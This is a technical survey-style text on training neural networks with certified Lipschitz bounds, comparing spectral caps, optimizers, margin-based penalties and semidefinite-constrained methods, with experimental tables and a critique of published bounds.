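An engineer can compute the product bound of any network after training. A training method that guarantees no layer's spectral norm exceeds s also lets the engineer choose the bound beforehand, because the product over D layers can't exceed s^D.

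Yoshida and Miyato (2017) proposed a spectral penalty, which adds the layers' spectral norms to the loss. A layer's spectral norm is its largest singular value, so the penalty doesn't directly shrink the smaller ones. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the norm stays small, because the rest of the loss can increase it. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) replaced the penalty with a hard limit on each layer's norm.

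Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its spectral norm. In the example, this also reduces the two singular values that were already within the limit, so the layer now passes on only a third of the signal in those directions. A cap changes only the singular values above the limit. It can be applied by computing all the singular values after every training step, but this is slow. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) approximates the cap using only matrix multiplications. For any matrix W, the product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W and the cubes of its singular values. Subtracting α times this product from W turns each singular value σ into σ − ασ³, which reduces large values much more than small ones. A second step turns each new value σ into σ + ασ³, which restores most of what the small values lost. With α = 0.05,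 the singular values 3, 1 and 1 become 1.87, 0.99 and 0.99.

Newhouse and colleagues call this a spectral soft cap. They also tried a "spectral hammer", which finds the largest singular value and sets it to the limit. This works when only one singular value exceeds the limit, but it can't guarantee a bound when several grow in the same step. With a limit of 1, for example, the hammer changes singular values of 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 2 and 1, so the spectral norm is still 2.

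The term "spectral weight decay" has two meanings. Newhouse and colleagues use it for shrinking the largest singular value. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, use it for subtracting the same amount from every singular value, which turns 3, 1 and 1 into 2.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Small singular values shrink proportionally more, in this example by 10%, compared with 3% for the largest. This makes language models easier to compress, which was the purpose, but it is an inefficient way to lower a Lipschitz bound, which depends on the largest singular value.

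Stopping power iteration too early can also invalidate a guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues used only two steps in some runs, and the norms were about 10% above the chosen limit. Recomputing the norms carefully after training is safer.

Convolutional layers are another source of error. A convolution applies a small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the matrix that describes the operation on the whole image. Early spectral-norm methods rearranged the kernel into a much smaller matrix and used the spectral norm of that. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that this smaller matrix's norm can't exceed the true norm, and that it becomes an upper bound only when multiplied by √n, where n is the largest number of kernel positions that cover the same pixel. This contradicts Gouk and colleagues, who describe the norm without that factor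 as a loose upper bound.

For example, a blurring filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square has a kernel with nine weights of 1/9. Written as a single row, the kernel has norm 1/3. But if the filter wraps around at the edges, it leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1. With n = 9, the corrected bound is √9 · 1/3 = 1, which is exact. Without the correction, the calculated bound for ten such layers would be 1/59,049, although their true Lipschitz constant is 1.

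### Why the optimizer matters

In each training step, the optimizer adds an update to the weights, and weight decay pulls the weights back toward zero. Whether this limits the spectral norm depends on how large the update can be. Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives all the singular values of the update matrix roughly the same size. The spectral norm of the update is then at most the learning rate η, provided that the approximation Muon uses never overshoots. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ in each step, the triangle inequality gives

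new norm ≤ (1 − ηλ) · old norm + η.

If the old norm is at most 1/λ, the right side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ, so the new norm is also at most 1/λ. If the norm starts above 1/λ, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ in every step. With λ = 0.1, each layer ends up with a norm of at most about 10, so a three-layer network has a product bound of at most about 1,000.

AdamW, the more common optimizer, scales the update of each weight separately. A typical weight changes by about η per step, but the spectral norm of the update can be much larger. For a 256 × 256 update, the norm is 256η if every entry is η, and about 32η if the entries are ±η with random signs. Weight decay with AdamW therefore doesn't cap the spectral norm of the weight matrix at 1/λ.

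Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on text by Shakespeare, varying the optimizer, the method for limiting the weights, the strength of the limit and the learning rate. The CIFAR-10 networks had three fully connected layers with 256 hidden units each. At the same Lipschitz bound, weight decay and spectral normalization both reached a lower validation loss with Muon than with AdamW. Of the methods they tried with AdamW, only the spectral hammer was competitive.

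They also compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, all with Muon as the optimizer. Spectral normalization and two kinds of cap had smaller bounds than weight decay and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. The remaining methods were up to four points less accurate than weight decay.

These comparisons show only the best run in each range of Lipschitz bounds. This slightly favors Muon on CIFAR-10, because it had 928 runs and AdamW had 682. All the CIFAR-10 runs also used the same random seed. But Muon's advantage appeared on both images and text, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

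### Two networks with the same accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues highlighted two CIFAR-10 networks that both had a clean accuracy of about 45%. The one trained using Muon with a soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8.

Both bounds use a rescaled norm, which divides a vector's length by the square root of its number of entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries and the logit vector has 10, so converting a bound to the ordinary Euclidean norm multiplies it by √(10/3072), or 0.057. The two bounds become about 0.87 and 435. With a logit margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.82 under the smaller bound and 0.0016 under the larger one. The AdamW network was more confident on clean images, so its margins were probably larger, but they would have to be 500 times as large to give the same radius.

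Newhouse and colleagues then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images. The accuracy of the network with the smaller bound declined gradually as the perturbations grew, and was clearly higher than the other network's at larger perturbations.

The pair illustrates that weight decay doesn't cap the bound under AdamW as it does under Muon. The AdamW network used λ = 0.1, which under Muon would have limited the rescaled bound to about 1,000, but its actual bound was more than seven times that. The two networks also differ in the method that limits their weights, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. An accuracy of 45% is low for CIFAR-10.

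### Large transformers

Newhouse and colleagues also applied their methods to a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on text from the internet. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz bound, because the effect of their attention layers can grow without limit as the inputs grow. So they rescaled the attention and the connections between layers, and removed the normalization layers. The bound limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the numerical vectors that represent the words.

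| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Standard transformer | none | 39.4% |

The rows with limits of 1 and 16 come from spectral normalization, and the row with a limit of 8 comes from the soft cap. The network with a limit of 16 also trained on four times as much text as the standard transformer.

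A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification. It corresponds to an average factor of 10¹¹ for each of the network's 24 blocks. The true constant is probably far smaller. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. This is only indirect evidence, because the size of the internal values doesn't measure how fast they change with the input. Limiting each matrix did make training more stable, since the same architecture failed to train without the limits.

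### Putting the bound into the loss function

The methods so far treat each layer separately. Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) instead computes the product bound L of the whole network during training and makes it part of the loss. The user chooses a target radius c, and the algorithm adds √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class before computing the loss. The correct class then stays ahead only if its margin was larger than √2·c·L, which means the certified radius is larger than c.

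The network from the first section has logits (4, 1, 0) and L = 10. If the first class is correct and c = 0.2, the algorithm adds 2.83 to the second and third logits, which gives (4, 3.83, 2.83). The probability of the correct class drops from 94% to 46%, which raises the loss. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the margin or lowering L. Simply scaling the logits down doesn't help. If c is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every image.

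The method adds little computation because power iteration needs only one extra input per layer, about as much work as adding one image to each batch. The weights change only slightly between steps, so the algorithm can start from its previous estimate of each spectral norm.

On MNIST, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. Part of this gain came from a tighter bound, as the ratio of L to the steepest slope Tsuzuku and colleagues could find fell from 39.9 to 1.42. But tightening can explain at most a 40-fold increase in the radius, which grew 85-fold, so the network itself must have become more robust too. An attack on the ordinary network succeeded with a median perturbation of 0.97, which is smaller than the new network's median certified radius. Høier and Zach point out that Tsuzuku and colleagues did not report the new network's test accuracy, so we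 don't know how the gain affected accuracy.

The trade-off is known for the larger network on SVHN, a house-number dataset. This table gives the accuracy under attack at three perturbation sizes. Parseval networks, the third method, keep their weight matrices close to orthogonal.

| Training | Clean | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
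| Spectral penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by about two points and more than doubled accuracy under attacks of size 0.5. A stronger attack might lower all the accuracies under attack. Surprisingly, the spectral penalty did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this partly to batch normalization, which divides a layer's output by its typical size. If a penalty halves the layer's weights, the typical size of the output halves too, so the division cancels the change and the network computes the same function. Lipschitz-margin training avoids this problem because it includes the normalization layers when it computes L.

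Leino, Wang and Fredrikson developed a related method, GloRo, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). A GloRo network has an extra class that means "not certified". To compute its logit, the method raises each competing class's logit by the most that class could gain on the predicted class within the target radius, then takes the highest result. The prediction is certified if the predicted class has a higher logit than the extra class. Training treats the extra class as a wrong answer, so the network learns to make predictions that are correct and certifiable.

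### A simple penalty on the product

Kuang and colleagues showed in 2026 that an even simpler method can work well. They add λL to the ordinary loss, where L is the product bound and λ is 0.01, and do not change the logits. In the MNIST networks with sine and cosine activations from the previous section, this penalty lowered the bound from 187 to 5.69 and the tightness ratio from 3.18 to 1.10. Test error also fell, from 1.70% to 1.41%. The difference is only 29 images out of 10,000, but it is larger than the variation between training runs.

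Certified accuracy rose too, so smaller logits alone don't explain the smaller L. Kuang and colleagues also attacked the networks with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the loss.

| Radius | Certified, no penalty | Certified, penalty | Under attack, no penalty | Under attack, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 85.5% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
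| 1/16 | 10.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| 1/8 | 0% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| 1/4 | 0% | 92.3% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 95.1% |

At a radius of 1/4, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 0% to 92.3% but accuracy under attack by only two percentage points. The ordinary network was already fairly robust against this attack, but its Lipschitz bound was too large to prove that robustness.

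A tighter bound alone would not have fixed this. The steepest pair of inputs in the ordinary network had a ratio of 58.99, so no valid global bound can be lower than that. Lowering the bound from 187 to 58.99 would make every certified radius 3.18 times as large, which would give the network a certified accuracy of 85.5% at a radius of about 1/10. The penalized network reaches 96.7% at the larger radius of 1/8.

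Kuang and colleagues normalize their images before training, so these radii may not be on the same scale as those from other MNIST experiments.

### Why the penalty makes the bound tighter

Kuang and colleagues argue that penalizing a loose bound can lead training to tighten the bound rather than restrict the network more than necessary. They first consider a network without activation functions that has to reproduce its input exactly. With two layers, one solution is W0 = diag(2, 1) and W1 = diag(0.5, 1). The product of these matrices is the identity, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 · 1 = 2. Minimizing the product bound makes it tight, because its minimum for such a network is also 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound reaches this minimum only if all the singular values within each matrix are equal.

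The spectral-norm penalty acts only on the largest singular value of each matrix, so the others can grow to match it without increasing the penalty. A matrix with singular values 3, 3 and 3 has the same spectral norm as one with 3, 1 and 1, but it can pass on more information. When the singular values are nearly equal, a layer stretches all directions by about the same amount, so mismatch between layers loosens the product bound less. Weight decay discourages this because it penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, which is 27 for 3, 3 and 3 but only 11 for 3, 1 and 1.

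The trained networks fit this explanation. With the penalty, most singular values were close to the largest one in their matrix, whereas without it they were spread out. This doesn't prove that the more equal singular values caused the tighter bound, but a similar pattern appeared when Kuang and colleagues measured distance by the largest change in any coordinate. For that distance, the relevant norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, and the penalty made the row sums more equal. The bound of a network with absolute-value activations fell from 20,649 to 152, and its tightness ratio fell from 83 to 3.4.

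On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, the bound of a network with one hidden layer fell from 179 to 5.84. The search found a pair of inputs with a ratio of 5.84, so the bound was essentially exact.

### Comparing penalties and activation functions

Kuang and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several other penalties. The conditioning penalty in the table is a modified weight decay meant to make the singular values more equal.

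| Penalty | L | Tightness ratio | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1/4 | Under attack at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.3 | 3.18 | 98.3% | 0% | 87.0% |
| Weight decay | 36.0 | 1.99 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 92.5% |
| Conditioning penalty | 35.5 | 1.95 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 92.5% |
| Sum of spectral norms | 11.2 | 1.22 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 93.4% |
| Product of spectral norms | 5.7 | 1.10 | 98.6% | 92.3% | 95.1% |

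Weight decay lowered the bound by a factor of five. Some of this was a real change in the function, because the new bound of 36.0 is below the steepest ratio found in the ordinary network, 58.99. Weight decay also produced most of the improvement under attack that the spectral penalties produced, but almost no inputs could be certified at a radius of 1/4.

The table includes only one strength per penalty, so it doesn't show the best that each method can do. Stronger weight decay would lower the bound further. The sum and product penalties are also closer than the table suggests. The gradient of the product penalty with respect to each spectral norm is proportional to L divided by that norm. For three equal norms and L = 11.2, this is about 5, compared with 1 for the sum, so the product is a stronger penalty at that point with the same λ. Kuang and colleagues say that tuning could explain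 the difference between the two. The main advantage of the product is that it is the bound one wants to lower.

The activation function had a smaller effect on the bound. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so a ReLU layer often stretches a perturbation less than its spectral norm allows. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. CReLU gives the next layer both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so one of the two always changes when x changes. Sine and cosine together have the same property, as does a combination of tanh with two other functions. For sine and cosine, this is because the squares of their slopes add up to 1. All the networks in this table had the product penalty.

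| Activation | L | Tightness ratio | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1/2 | Under attack at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.37 | 1.08 | 98.25% | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| CReLU | 5.49 | 1.19 | 98.51% | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Absolute value | 5.00 | 1.02 | 98.34% | 78.2% | 92.9% |
| Cosine and sine | 5.66 | 1.10 | 98.60% | 68.7% | 95.1% |
| Tanh combination | 5.24 | 1.10 | 98.73% | 77.0% | 95.6% |

ReLU had the largest bound and the lowest accuracy in every column. Kuang and colleagues also describe its bounds as the loosest, but in this experiment CReLU had the higher tightness ratio. The combined activations have an advantage unrelated to their slopes, because they pass two or three values per unit to the next layer, which gives that layer two or three times as many weights. The fairest comparison is between ReLU and the absolute value, which give networks of the same size. Switching from ReLU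 to the absolute value raised certified accuracy by 24 points and accuracy under attack by less than one point.

For ReLU, certified accuracy is 38 points below accuracy under attack, although L is at most 8% too large, so a tighter global bound could close little of this gap. Local bounds might close more.

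## What does training under a semidefinite Lipschitz constraint gain over weight decay?

Semidefinite-constrained training controls a network's Lipschitz bound directly, by making LipSDP part of training, whereas weight decay lowers the bound only as a side effect of shrinking the weights. In 2020, Pauli and colleagues used semidefinite-constrained training to bring L below 10 on MNIST with almost no loss of accuracy, while a network with weight decay and a similar L was six percentage points less accurate. Later methods are faster and work on larger networks. But none of the direct comparisons with weight decay includes certified accuracy, and some of the published bounds may be too small to be valid.

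### Making the inequality linear in the weights

LipSDP was designed for trained networks, whose weights are known, so the solver only has to find the multipliers T that give the smallest L². During training the weights are unknown too. In the matrix P for a network with one hidden layer, the block T·W0 then multiplies two unknowns, and the block W1ᵀW1 − 2T is quadratic in W1. The inequality is no longer convex, so a semidefinite solver can't handle it.

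Pauli and colleagues removed the first problem by choosing T in advance and keeping it fixed. They removed the second with a Schur complement, a standard technique that replaces a square with a larger matrix. It works because, for any vector z,

2z · (W1v) − ‖z‖² ≤ ‖W1v‖²,

with equality when z = W1v. We can therefore replace ‖W1v‖² in the LipSDP inequality with the left side, provided that the inequality then holds for every z as well as every u and v. The new matrix has a third row and column for z:

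```
[ −L²·I    W0ᵀT    0   ]
[ T·W0     −2T     W1ᵀ ]
[ 0        W1      −I  ]
```

With T fixed, every entry of the matrix is linear in L² and the weights. So if the matrix has no positive eigenvalue with either of two sets of weights, it has none with their average, and a solver can search all the allowed weights.

Fixing T rules out some networks, because the squares of the weights leaving hidden unit i can then add up to at most 2tᵢ, however large L is. In the worked example for LipSDP, T = diag(0.01, 100) gave a bound of 1. Swapping the two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged but gives the first unit an outgoing weight of 10. The square of that weight is 100, which exceeds the limit of 0.02, so no value of L satisfies the inequality with the same T.

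Fixing T restricts the weights of a ReLU network but doesn't further restrict the functions it can compute. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights changes the multiplier the unit needs but not what the network computes, so any certified network can be rescaled to fit the chosen T. Pauli and colleagues used tanh units, which can't be rescaled this way, so the choice of T matters more for their networks. They suggest taking T from a LipSDP run on a network already trained with or without weight decay.

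### Two copies of the weights

Gradient descent is good at reducing the loss, and a semidefinite solver is good at enforcing the matrix inequality. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) lets each work on its own copy of the weights and gradually brings the copies together. Each round has three steps:

1. Gradient descent updates the first copy to reduce the loss, with an extra term that pulls it toward the second copy.
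2. The solver updates the second copy. It looks for weights that satisfy the inequality and are close to the first copy.
3. The algorithm adds the remaining difference to a running total, which strengthens the pull in the next round.

Suppose the model has only one weight w, the loss is (w − 3)²/2, and the constraint is w ≤ 2. If the second copy starts at 2 and both pulls have strength 1, the first copy moves to 2.5, then 2.25, then 2.125. The running total keeps growing until the first copy reaches 2.

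Pauli and colleagues developed two versions. The penalized version adds μL² to the loss, and the solver chooses L together with the second copy of the weights. A larger μ gives a smaller bound. In the enforced version, the user sets L beforehand and the solver keeps the second copy's bound at or below L, so the bound holds for that copy after every round, even if training stops early. It doesn't hold for the first copy until the two copies agree.

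They aren't guaranteed to agree, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, identify this as a weakness of the method.

### Results on MNIST and a two-dimensional example

Pauli and colleagues tested the penalized version on two problems. In the first, a network with two hidden layers of 10 units classified points in a plane into three classes. In the second, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units classified MNIST images, which a pooling layer first reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. In both cases, semidefinite training started from the network trained with weight decay.

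| Problem | Training | Clean accuracy | L | Cross-entropy loss | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D points | Plain | 88.66% | 242 | 0.07 | 12.6 |
| 2D points | Weight decay | 86.10% | 69.5 | 0.27 | 16.9 |
| 2D points | Semidefinite | 90.56% | 67.2 | 0.22 | 531 |
| MNIST | Plain | 96.65% | 96.6 | 0.09 | 56.4 |
| MNIST | Weight decay | 90.58% | 9.49 | 0.26 | 57.4 |
| MNIST | Semidefinite | 96.45% | 8.74 | 0.20 | 2,566 |

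On MNIST, the plain network got 20 more test images right than the semidefinite one, a difference within sampling error. The network with weight decay got 587 fewer right than the semidefinite one. On the 2D points, the semidefinite network was the most accurate of the three. Pauli and colleagues think the plain network overfitted there and weight decay prevented a good fit.

However, accuracy and L alone can't establish an advantage. Dividing the last layer of the plain MNIST network by 11 lowers its L to 8.8 and leaves its accuracy at 96.65%, which roughly matches the semidefinite network on both measures. But this kind of rescaling never improves the certified radii.

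Pauli and colleagues didn't report margins, but the cross-entropy loss allows a rough estimate. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A loss of 0.20 therefore corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.20), or 82%. If a single rival class has the remaining 18%, the logit margin is 1.5, and if all nine rivals share it equally, the margin is 3.7. With L = 8.74, these margins give certified radii of 0.12 and 0.30.

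| MNIST network | Probability of correct class | L | Estimated certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91% | 96.6 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Weight decay | 77% | 9.49 | 0.09–0.25 |
| Semidefinite | 82% | 8.74 | 0.12–0.30 |

A few badly misclassified images can raise the average loss a lot, so the radii for most images are probably larger than estimated. The estimate suggests that weight decay provides most of the increase in radius and that the semidefinite constraint adds another 20–35%. The constraint's larger benefit is in accuracy. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the network with weight decay has a certified accuracy of at most 90.58% on the test images at any radius.

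The comparison includes only one strength of weight decay per problem. A weaker penalty would have given higher accuracy and a larger L, and might have given similar radii. A proper comparison would require training networks with many strengths of each method and plotting certified accuracy at several radii. There was time to try more strengths of weight decay, because the semidefinite network took as long to train as 44 networks with weight decay.

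The comparison also doesn't include a spectral penalty. Kuang and colleagues tested spectral penalties on MNIST and got a similar L with about 98.5% clean accuracy and no semidefinite solver. Their networks were larger and their images were scaled differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But weight decay is a weak baseline for L below 10, so beating it doesn't show that the semidefinite constraint is necessary.

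Pauli and colleagues also measured accuracy on MNIST images with added Gaussian or uniform noise. They report an advantage for the semidefinite network only when the noise is weak. Part of that advantage over weight decay is the six-point difference on clean images, which carries over when only a little noise is added.

### A faster method and a different result

In the MNIST experiment, the semidefinite solver took 111 seconds and gradient descent took 365. With larger networks, the solver would soon take up most of the training time, because its running time grows cubically.

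In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) replace ADMM with a barrier method, which needs no solver. They flip the signs in the matrix inequality, so that the matrix M must have only positive eigenvalues, and add −ρ · log det M to the loss. Because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, this term grows without limit as the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, which pushes the weights back from the edge of the allowed region. Ordinary gradient descent can minimize the sum over the weights and the multipliers T together.

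Training has to start inside the allowed region, which is easy because sufficiently small weights satisfy any bound. A large step could still jump over the barrier, so after each step the program tries to compute a Cholesky factorization of M, which exists only if all the eigenvalues of M are positive. Computing the gradient requires this factorization anyway. Since M links only neighbouring layers, the factorization splits into a series of smaller ones.

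The 2022 results are averages over 20 random starting points. The table gives training time as a multiple of the time for a plain network in the same software. "Projection" means a solver moves the weights back into the allowed region after every step.

| Problem | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean L | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D points | Plain | 86.8% | 10,780 | 1 |
| 2D points | Projection | 90.2% | 48.3 | 7.4 |
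| 2D points | ADMM | 85.1% | 46.1 | 78.7 |
| 2D points | Barrier | 90.3% | 43.9 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Plain | 97.8% | 597 | 1 |
| MNIST | Barrier | 98.2% | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 2020 code | Plain | 96.2% | 999 | 1 |
| MNIST, 2020 code | ADMM | 88.3% | 7.8 | 104 |

On MNIST, the barrier method gave a Lipschitz bound 36 times smaller than the plain network's and took only 1.7 times as long. The limit on L was 20 for MNIST, compared with 50 for the 2D points.

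The last row weakens the 2020 result, in which a single ADMM network reached 96.45% accuracy with L = 8.74. In the 2022 experiments, the same method averaged 88.3% with L = 7.8 over 20 starting points, which is less accurate than the 2020 network with weight decay. The setups can't have been identical, since the plain network's L was 999 in 2022 and 96.6 in 2020, and the slightly smaller L may also have lowered ADMM's accuracy somewhat. But ADMM evidently doesn't reach 96.45% in general. The 2022 experiments didn't include weight decay, so they don't show how the barrier method compares with it.

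Pauli and colleagues also applied the barrier method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Their variant calls for a 1-Lipschitz discriminator. Clipping the weights gave an average L of 0.005, far too restrictive, while a common gradient penalty gave 1,234 and the barrier method gave 1.4. The barrier method's figure is above 1 because they checked the finished networks with a looser bound than the one they used in training, as full LipSDP took too much computation for these convolutional networks.

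### Convex training of shallow networks

Yin and Lesage-Landry improve on ADMM's result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. They start from a trained network and record which hidden units are on for each training example. They then fix these on-off patterns, the outgoing weights and the multipliers. With these fixed, the network's outputs on the training data are linear in the remaining weights, so the squared error is convex. The matrix inequality is also linear in those weights, so a solver can find the best weights that preserve the patterns.

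The starting network is one of the candidates, so the result can't have a higher training objective, which is the squared error plus a penalty on L². The method then runs LipSDP to find better multipliers for the new weights, and repeats both steps. The objective never increases from one round to the next.

On five regression problems with 100 hidden units, the method's objective was on average 4–7% lower than ADMM's. This required preserving all the patterns. When Yin and Lesage-Landry used a random half, the objective was higher than ADMM's on every problem and about doubled on two. A lower objective can come from a smaller error, a smaller L or both, and regression has no classes to certify. The experiment therefore shows that ADMM stops somewhat short of the best solution, but not how much certified accuracy a classifier loses as a result.

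### Lip-Loop

Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, propose two further methods. The first, Lip-Loop, lets the solver choose the multipliers and the weights at the same time. It uses a loop transformation, a technique from control theory that splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, the split is

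ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2.

The linear part can be merged with the weight matrices. The remainder, |v|, has slopes between −1 and 1, so the slope limits simplify to b² ≤ a², where a is the change in a unit's input and b is the change in its output. After a change of variables that uses the inverse of T, the matrix inequality is jointly linear in L², the multipliers and the transformed weights.

Only the solver's step is convex in this method, which Abdeen and colleagues call a convex training framework. In a network with one hidden layer, the transformed weights include the product W1W0/2, which isn't linear in the original weights. The method therefore needs ADMM to keep the original and transformed weights consistent, and Abdeen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not converge.

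The certificate is also less direct than in the 2020 method. The solver's copy of the weights is a usable network in that method, but in Lip-Loop it may not correspond to any network of the original form, because nothing forces its blocks to satisfy relations such as the product above exactly. Training stops when the two copies agree to within a tolerance, and L holds exactly only for the solver's copy. A final LipSDP run would give a certified bound for the trained network itself, but Abdeen and colleagues don't report one.

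Abdeen and colleagues also argue that earlier methods lose accuracy by setting the lower slope limit α to 0. For ReLU and tanh, 0 is the correct limit over all inputs. Lip-Loop can use higher limits by computing them from bounds on the input, but the resulting L is a local bound, so comparing it with a global one is misleading. Abdeen and colleagues don't report which limits they used in their experiments.

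The first experiment repeats the two problems from 2020 with several training methods. The second new method, RS-LMI, appears in the last row.

| Training | 2D accuracy | 2D L | MNIST accuracy | MNIST L | MNIST loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.0% | 339.1 | 96.5% | 140.6 | 0.10 |
| Weight decay | 80.5% | 56.7 | 90.4% | 15.3 | 0.27 |
| ADMM (2020) | 88.7% | 49.4 | 96.3% | 13.2 | 0.21 |
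| Barrier (2022) | 90.4% | 42.8 | 97.2% | 16.9 | 0.19 |
| Lip-Loop | 91.2% | 35.2 | 97.1% | 9.8 | 0.18 |
| RS-LMI | 90.5% | 36.9 | 97.8% | 10.3 | 0.20 |

On MNIST, Lip-Loop was 6.7 points more accurate than weight decay, and its Lipschitz bound was 36% smaller. The radii, estimated from the loss as before, are 0.05–0.16 for weight decay and 0.12–0.28 for Lip-Loop, which is about a twofold improvement. This is larger than the improvement in 2020, mainly because the network with weight decay has a larger L here. Again, the paper reports only one strength of weight decay and no margins or certified accuracies.

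The advantage over the barrier method is less clear. The barrier method keeps L below a limit the user chooses, so its L of 16.9 may only reflect a high limit. In 2022 the limit was 20 and L was 16.7. With a limit of 10, the barrier method's accuracy might have been lower or about the same.

The 2D results also differ from those of 2020, when the semidefinite network was more accurate than the plain one. Here the plain network is the most accurate by almost five points.

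Abdeen and colleagues also tested noise accuracy on MNIST, averaging over 10 trials. Their figure is labelled as showing Lip-Loop, and they compare it only with weight decay, leaving out RS-LMI, the barrier method and the plain network. They report that Lip-Loop had the highest accuracy at all noise levels, while accuracy with weight decay declined more smoothly from a lower starting point, but they give no numbers. Without results for the plain network, we can't tell whether Lip-Loop improved noise accuracy or merely avoided the damage that strong weight decay did to clean accuracy.

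### RS-LMI

Lip-Loop needs a solver and is too slow for large networks. RS-LMI (randomized subspace linear matrix inequalities) replaces the single large inequality with a small one for each layer. It relies on a theorem which states that, if the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, LipSDP splits into separate problems for the layers. The solution for a layer with weights W is the smallest τ for which

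τI − WᵀW

has no negative eigenvalue. This τ is the square of W's spectral norm, so according to the theorem the LipSDP bound equals the product of the spectral norms.

That is false in general. In the worked example for LipSDP, the product bound is 100 and the LipSDP bound is 1. It is also false for trained networks. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) reports a trained network with a semidefinite bound of 1, although the product of its spectral norms was about 65.9.

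The product of the exact spectral norms is still a valid bound, so the error doesn't by itself invalidate the certificates. But it makes RS-LMI a spectral-norm method, without the tightness that makes LipSDP attractive. Abdeen and colleagues estimate that RS-LMI is 10–50 times faster than solving a semidefinite program for each layer, but this speedup is much less useful because power iteration finds the same spectral norms without any semidefinite program.

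A more serious problem is that RS-LMI doesn't use the exact spectral norms. To save computation, it uses sketching, which tests the inequality only in a random m-dimensional subspace of the layer's n-dimensional input space. Suppose that n = 1,024 and m = 64, and that a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and shrinks all others to zero. A unit vector in that direction, projected onto a random 64-dimensional subspace, has a length of only about √(64/1,024) = 1/4. The layer therefore stretches vectors in the subspace by a factor of at most about 1, and the test accepts a spectral norm of 1 when the true value is 4.

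In general, the test can miss a spectral norm that is too large by a factor of about √(n/m). If that factor were 4 in every layer of a six-layer network, the product would be too small by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. Real layers stretch many directions, so the error is usually smaller. But RS-LMI draws the subspace once and keeps it throughout training, so the network can learn large weights in directions that the test never covers, and the error then has no limit.

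Abdeen and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as a guarantee that the sketch preserves the bound with high probability. Under the lemma, a random projection roughly preserves the lengths of a given set of vectors chosen independently of the projection. But a spectral norm depends on every direction, and the weights are no longer independent of the sketch once training uses it.

The penalty that RS-LMI minimizes also differs slightly from the test. If G is the random matrix that defines the subspace, the test compares GᵀWᵀWG with τGᵀG, while the penalty compares it with τI. The two agree only if the columns of G are perpendicular and have length 1. With a larger G, the penalty may overestimate the norm instead.

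Even without a sketch, the penalty would make τ too small. For each layer, RS-LMI minimizes τ plus α times the squared amount by which the eigenvalues of WᵀW exceed τ. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 4, so that the spectral norm is 2, and the others are well below that. The method then minimizes

τ + α(4 − τ)².

The minimum is at τ = 4 − 1/(2α), which is below 4 for every finite α. With α = 1, τ is 3.5 and the estimated norm is 1.87, while the true norm is 2. Over three such layers, the product of the true norms is 22% larger than the product of the estimates.

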